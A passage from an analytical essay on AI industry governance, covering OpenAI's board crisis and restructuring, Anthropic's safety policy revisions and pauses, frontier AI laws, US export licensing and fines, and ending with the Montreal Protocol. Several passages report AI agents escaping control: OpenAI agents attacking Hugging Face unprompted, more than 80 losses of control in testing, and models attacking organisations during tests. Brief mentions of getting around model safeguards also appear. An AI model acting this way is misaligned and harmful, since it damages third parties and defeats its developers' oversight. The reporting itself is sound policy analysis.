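The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave.

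The board kept its full legal power throughout, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, who could move to another company within days. Using that power therefore threatened to destroy the organization the board was supposed to govern. Whether a founding rule like this works depends on the payoffs of people it does not bind.

Safety and profit do not fully explain the crisis, however. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Employees may have acted as much from loyalty as for money. Reuters reported that the directors approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. That is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival, though it had little to do with the situation the Charter describes.

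### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. OpenAI said that other companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut a $40 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

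After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company still dropped the profit cap, and Altman gave competition as the reason. He told employees that the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, with these shares:

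| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit)** | about 26% |
| **Microsoft** | about 27% |
| **Employees and other investors** | about 47% |

A simplified comparison shows what the nonprofit gave up financially. Let $V$ be everything OpenAI ever pays out, and $C$ the most that all the capped investors and employees could have received. Under the old rule the nonprofit got $V - C$, once the others had reached their caps. Under the new one it gets $0.26V$. The old rule was better for the nonprofit if

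$$V - C > 0.26\,V, \quad\text{or}\quad V > 1.35\,C.$$

The nonprofit therefore gains if OpenAI does moderately well and loses if OpenAI does extremely well, which is the case the cap was meant for. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would offset part of that loss. OpenAI has not published $C$.

The nonprofit's control survived better than the profit cap did. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them. Its safety committee can halt a release, and the Group's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The attorneys general obtained these terms because a charity cannot simply give away its assets. The founders' choice of a nonprofit in 2015 still had an effect ten years later because public officials with power over the deal insisted on these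 terms. The main weakness is that almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion of new investment at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would fall to about 22%. Its right to appoint the directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

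### Anthropic's board and trust

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he called the result almost a "side-by-side experiment". It is a poor experiment because the people who left had chosen to go and had already learned from OpenAI's first years. OpenAI and Anthropic also copy each other and compete for the same staff, customers and investors, whereas the biologists who studied bacteria with different pasts kept their populations in separate flasks.

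Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning. That form lets directors put the public purpose ahead of profit in a given decision but does little to make them do so, since under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, Musk's AI company, had quietly done so the year before.

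The more unusual part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and, within about four years, a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change these rules without the trustees' consent. The trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, but it would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board if most of the staff disagreed.

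Anthropic has since given the trust more responsibilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the trustees can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a dangerous model mainly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous too, both the board and the trust must approve the report containing that argument.

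### What Anthropic promised about pausing

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

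Anthropic has revised the policy eight times up to July 2026:

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0 (September 2023)** | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if protections fall behind | It might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless scaling |
| **2.0 (October 2024)** | It keeps its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | If a rival passes a danger threshold without protections, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
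| **2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025)** | Same commitment | Same exception |
| **3.0 (February 2026)** | It will delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | It "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" |
| **3.1 (April 2026)** | It adds that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" in other cases | Same conditions |
| **3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 (April, May and July 2026)** | It "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | Same conditions |

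The early versions of Anthropic's safety policy did affect decisions. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei delayed the release by almost a week for tests and called the decision painful. The tests found the model less capable than staff had feared, so it remains unknown whether Anthropic would have accepted a delay of months.

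Version 2.2 looks more like bending a rule. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Anthropic's third level of security had to stop, eight days before Anthropic first activated that level. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

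Version 3.0 made the largest change by separating what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says the reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time he doubted that it made sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

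Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was less of a break than it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as an abandoned commitment and a reason to trust Anthropic's other commitments less. Both descriptions fit the text. Before 2026, the policy required Anthropic to pause by default, though rivals' behaviour could justify an exception. Since then, it has required a pause only if rivals' behaviour allows it.

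The current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that can dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must match them. If Anthropic had five such rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could.

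Neither commitment applies when Anthropic and a careless rival are nearly level, which is when unsafe work has the highest payoff in the race game. Anthropic's new policy resembles the strategy in that game of starting safe and then copying the rival, which works when the prize is distant and fails when one unsafe round is enough to win. Anthropic could answer that a developer that keeps its promise to work safely against an unsafe rival does even worse. That is true in the model, but the model assumes all safe developers are alike. The people making the argument also profit from it, and whether the world is better off with Anthropic near the front depends on what Anthropic does there.

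Anthropic said that the threshold for that level of capability had also proven difficult to define in practice, and it revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration looks likely. In the July version, research that AI has greatly sped up does not count if other factors keep overall progress steady or slow it down. Nothing public shows that competition led to the revisions.

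Competition weakens outside supervision even when a company invites it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

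On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Meeting the threshold does not automatically lead to a pause, because the conditions about rivals still apply.

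The targets that replaced the old promises are easier to keep. One was for Anthropic to get around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this target as met in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can meet such a target without slowing down, which is probably why it can commit to one regardless of what its rivals do.

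### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to change the rest of the industry by example, because they never expected good values at one company to be enough. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes three ways it happens: other companies can adopt published safety methods, job candidates prefer responsible employers, and detailed public analyses of risk improve oversight. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

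If this works, a good starting point at one company changes the payoffs for the others. A rival without the practice loses recruits, so adopting it becomes profitable even for managers who don't care about safety. The effect should be strongest for inexpensive practices that recruits can see. A six-month pause is expensive, and recruits who want to work on the best models might even dislike it.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The other nine were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

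Government pressure also led companies to adopt these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got 16 companies to promise them, and most of the eleven appeared after that. Anthropic had already shown what a framework could look like, which probably made it easier for governments to ask for them and for companies to comply. According to GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same frameworks.

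Exceptions that apply when a rival is careless have also spread. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such clauses, one careless company can free all the others from their promises.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because other companies copy the speed as well as the precautions, and the precautions are still far from adequate. Whether he is right depends on how much safer the frameworks made the companies' conduct, compared with how much faster Anthropic's presence made the race. Nobody has measured either effect, and the number of frameworks cannot settle the question.

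### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026, but only briefly. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later estimated the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They work at the companies with the best-known founding commitments, and they asked for a change that no company could make alone.

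That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in September while the company added new guardrails.

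In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building new AI as reasons to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Altman promised the same on the day the essay appeared. The race to the top worked as intended here, and quickly, on a visible measure that required fairly little sacrifice. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

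On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend, and that no incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued.

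A six-week delay could matter commercially. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The delay seems to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. One reason is that research continues while the large training run waits. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

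The figure measures only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could be worth more than three days if Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to protect the model from theft or to find a flaw in its training, but nobody outside the company can yet say whether they will.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would impose 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. The AI Futures Project estimates larger effects for these waiting periods:

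| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The first row assumes the waiting period stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the second assumes developers apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. A repeated wait has more effect than a single delay because each model helps build the next.

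It is hard to tell how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Investors may have seen the delay as good news or as unimportant. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the price is weak evidence either way.

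The same article makes the stronger criticism that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training, and it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and had listed losing ground to competitors as a risk. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. But it began before the essay that presented it was published, and Anthropic's newest products went on sale on schedule.

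When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's record, Amodei pointed to the Mythos delay, strict biological filters and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the abandoned promise to pause alone. Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead through the choices Amodei cited, so competition has not removed its founders' values. But most of those choices left it near the front of the race, and it abandoned the commitment that could have taken it out of the race.

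Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. They agree that voluntary restraint by companies is not enough. Amodei wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and asked for a law that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

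## Penalties and licences in AI law

Some laws already bind all the leading AI companies. The European Union and California regulate developers of *frontier* models, the most advanced ones, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the US government also used trade law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Such measures remove the unsafe outcome only if cutting corners stops paying. Suppose a company gains $G$ by cutting corners, and authorities catch it with probability $p$. It then pays a fine $F$ and loses sales worth $M$ because it has to take its model off the market. Cutting corners stops paying when

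$$p\,(F + M) > G.$$

A law has to pass this test even for a company whose rivals are all careless, because in the race game a moderate penalty left both the safe and unsafe outcomes stable.

### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to follow EU copyright rules and publish summaries of the models' training data. According to ComplianceHub, providers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations must also assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

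These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could punish breaches only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests. The Commission replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. An amending law has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but it did not change when enforcement began for general-purpose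 models.

The strictest requirements in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

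New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, with some additions such as ownership disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

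The other maximum fines in this table come from the European Commission's *Article 101* and Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*.

| | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of last year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission's AI Office | Fines possible since 2 August |
| **SB 53** | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General | In force since 1 January |
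| **RAISE Act** | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum fine in about eight minutes and to the RAISE Act's $3 million fine in about 23 minutes.

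The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is much larger. At its recent third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and the fine could reach about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so fast-growing companies face smaller fines relative to their current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year at that rate comes to $5.6 billion, which gives a maximum fine of $168 million, less than one day of its recent revenue.

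To see what these fines might deter, suppose that skipping six weeks of safety work brings forward a model that raises Anthropic's revenue by 10%. The company gains about $780 million in sales. Neither a $1 million fine nor a $168 million fine would change that decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. A $2 billion fine would deter the shortcut if the chance of paying it were above 38%.

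Costs would reduce the gain, but being ahead may be worth far more than six weeks of sales. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March. If a shortcut added 1% to that value, the gain would be $8.5 billion, more than four times the $2 billion fine. The state fines therefore hardly affect the payoffs. The EU's fines could deter modest shortcuts, but probably not one that might decide the race.

The chance of detection is hard to estimate. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people in the summer of 2026, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In May the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, according to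 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can now fine a company for refusing access. That fine has the same 3% ceiling as the fine for an underlying breach, but the Commission will always know when a company has refused.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He has also asked the court to change how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

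Taking away the profit a company makes by cutting corners is a penalty that rises with the gain, but it never makes the company expect to lose money. If authorities catch the company a quarter of the time, it keeps its profit the other three quarters. To deter it, a court would have to take the profit and add a fine of more than three times that amount.

California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped move the state budget from deficit to surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state still sued OpenAI, but this dependence may make officials reluctant to seek remedies that would seriously hurt the companies.

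### Taking a model off the market

Blocking a model can cost a company far more than a fine. If a model brings in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, each day without it costs $37 million. An hour costs more than SB 53's maximum fine, and eight weeks cost more than a $2 billion EU fine. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss also rises with the model's value. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the US Congress has given no agency a similar AI-specific power.

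On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary alternative. Agencies would develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

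In a letter ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

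Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official as saying the government had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Fable returned on 1 July.

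At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It got approval for a broad launch in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when to allow public release, and companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, Conner points out that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

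"Licensing" fairly describes how the system worked that summer, but the system's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had also published three opinions saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has asked a court to cancel the order.

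The larger problem for safety is that a sanction deters carelessness only if careful companies can expect to avoid it. If authorities block careful companies with probability $q$, the test becomes

$$(p - q)(F + M) > G.$$

If a block costs $2 billion and happens to careless developers 30% of the time and careful ones 25% of the time, being careful saves a company only $100 million on average. Anthropic says that it and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the shutdown arbitrary and says it is unclear whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic. When companies can't tell why a model was shut down, they have more reason to stay on good terms with the government than to improve their safeguards.

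Controlling releases also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the two models involved was not public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic said in June that it supported a power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was fair and set out in law. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company was showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could act, according to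 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Independent evaluators would examine the companies regularly and report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what they found. This arrangement could make detection much more likely than it would be if a small government office did the examining.

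The threshold for acting on the evaluators' findings attracted most of the criticism. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the threshold excludes smaller disasters and whole categories of harm, such as fraud. The requirement that harm be "imminent" may be harder to meet than the one on scale. None of the AI incidents of 2026 had caused damage on the required scale, so a judge would have to act on a prediction that something much worse was about to happen.

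Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives that would grant much stronger powers to write rules and to stop a model in an emergency. Bullock also saw a case for weaker powers if people don't trust the president to use them fairly, because a president could easily turn them against a disfavoured company. Mowshowitz reprints Bullock's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and reads the draft as a sign that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone.

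Both readings fit a company that had recently lost its best products for 19 days. A court hearing would lower $q$ by protecting careful developers from arbitrary blocks, but the high threshold also lowers $p$ by protecting careless ones. Congress could keep the hearing and lower the threshold.

### Repeal and pre-emption

A company that expects a law to be repealed has less reason to obey it. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of being caught if the law stays in force, and a 40% chance that the law is repealed first. Its chance of paying the penalty is then 30%, so the penalty has to be two thirds larger to deter it as much as it would if repeal were impossible.

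AI rules could realistically be repealed or weakened. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 AI order less than 15 months after it was issued, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. New York cut the fines in its AI law by 90% before any could be imposed.

Federal law can also override state laws, which is called *pre-emption*. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025. That December, an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

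Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied against the ten-year ban. But Anthropic's own draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that pre-emption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not set such a standard.

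To guard against repeal, the Atlantic Council proposes putting the rules in a statute, since the next president can cancel an executive order. Overlapping laws also help, because Congress can override California's and New York's laws but not the EU's. If a law is in force long enough, its effects may outlast its repeal, as with Frankfurt's air hub.

### Moving to a laxer jurisdiction

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains that the EU's rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a developer cannot escape them by moving its headquarters. It would have to give up its European customers. If those customers brought in a fifth of revenue, a company of Anthropic's size would lose almost $14 billion a year to avoid a fine of at most $2 billion. It might still leave if following the rules would make it lose the lead in the race.

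Rivals that never operated under the rules are harder to regulate. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the US framework depends on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models, including the leading Chinese ones. Europe can ban the sale of such a model, but no regulator can recall copies already downloaded. A country that restrains only its own developers may lose ground, like the taxing country in Bostrom's argument.

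That fear can weaken a law before it is passed. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew a draft of the executive order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it might slow American companies in the race with China. A government with a large market has some influence over foreign developers, but regulating those that don't need its customers would require an agreement between governments.

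### Rules that reward paperwork

SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A company that promises six weeks of testing and does four is therefore more likely to be fined than one that promises two and does two. This makes companies' promises more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

Thresholds on computing power create a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can keep a training run just below the limit, or add dangerous abilities through cheap later training that does not count towards it. The article recommends using computing power only as a first filter, alongside tests of the model's abilities and incident reports. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

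Paperwork can also help authorities find out what a company is doing. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's suit compares such incidents with the company's public assurances and argues that the assurances were deceptive. No court has ruled on this yet, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If the state wins, all of these companies will face greater legal risk for false assurances. Some may respond by saying less, so penalties for deception have to be combined with the duty to report incidents.

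### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can also do harm. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad. Blocking a model also stops people from using it to find and fix software flaws, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders objected to the Fable order. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around the safeguards justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

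Officials could also abuse the power to block releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a government with this power would demand a say in what models tell people. Conner, from the other side of American politics, shares that worry. The risk of abuse is a good argument for public criteria and judicial review. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, since courts already supervise officials with similar powers in other industries.

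OpenAI has argued that society becomes safer by adapting to widely available AI, much as it made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. But governments often had to make people wear seat belts, and traffic laws work partly through fines. The comparison therefore supports making AI widely available with penalties for careless use.

How strict the rules should be depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a mandatory waiting period for new models costs developers and users $20 billion a year. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent twenty $1 billion accidents a year, the size used in Anthropic's draft, which seems unlikely. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, the rule would only have to reduce its yearly chance by one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% should reject the rule, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify the cost,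 while someone who puts it at 10% should accept the rule if it removes more than a tenth of the risk.

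## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that made joining pay

No government can force another to sign a treaty, and each may prefer to leave a shared problem for the others to solve. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known case of governments overcoming these obstacles by changing one another's payoffs.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise through the atmosphere and destroy ozone. CFCs do this wherever people release them, so a country gets only part of the benefit of its own cuts, and it benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none.

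### How the treaty works

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required members to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then halve it by 1998. Members later tightened this to a cut of three quarters from 1994 and a complete stop from 1996, except for essential uses. The limits apply to production and to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by closing its own factories and importing CFCs instead.

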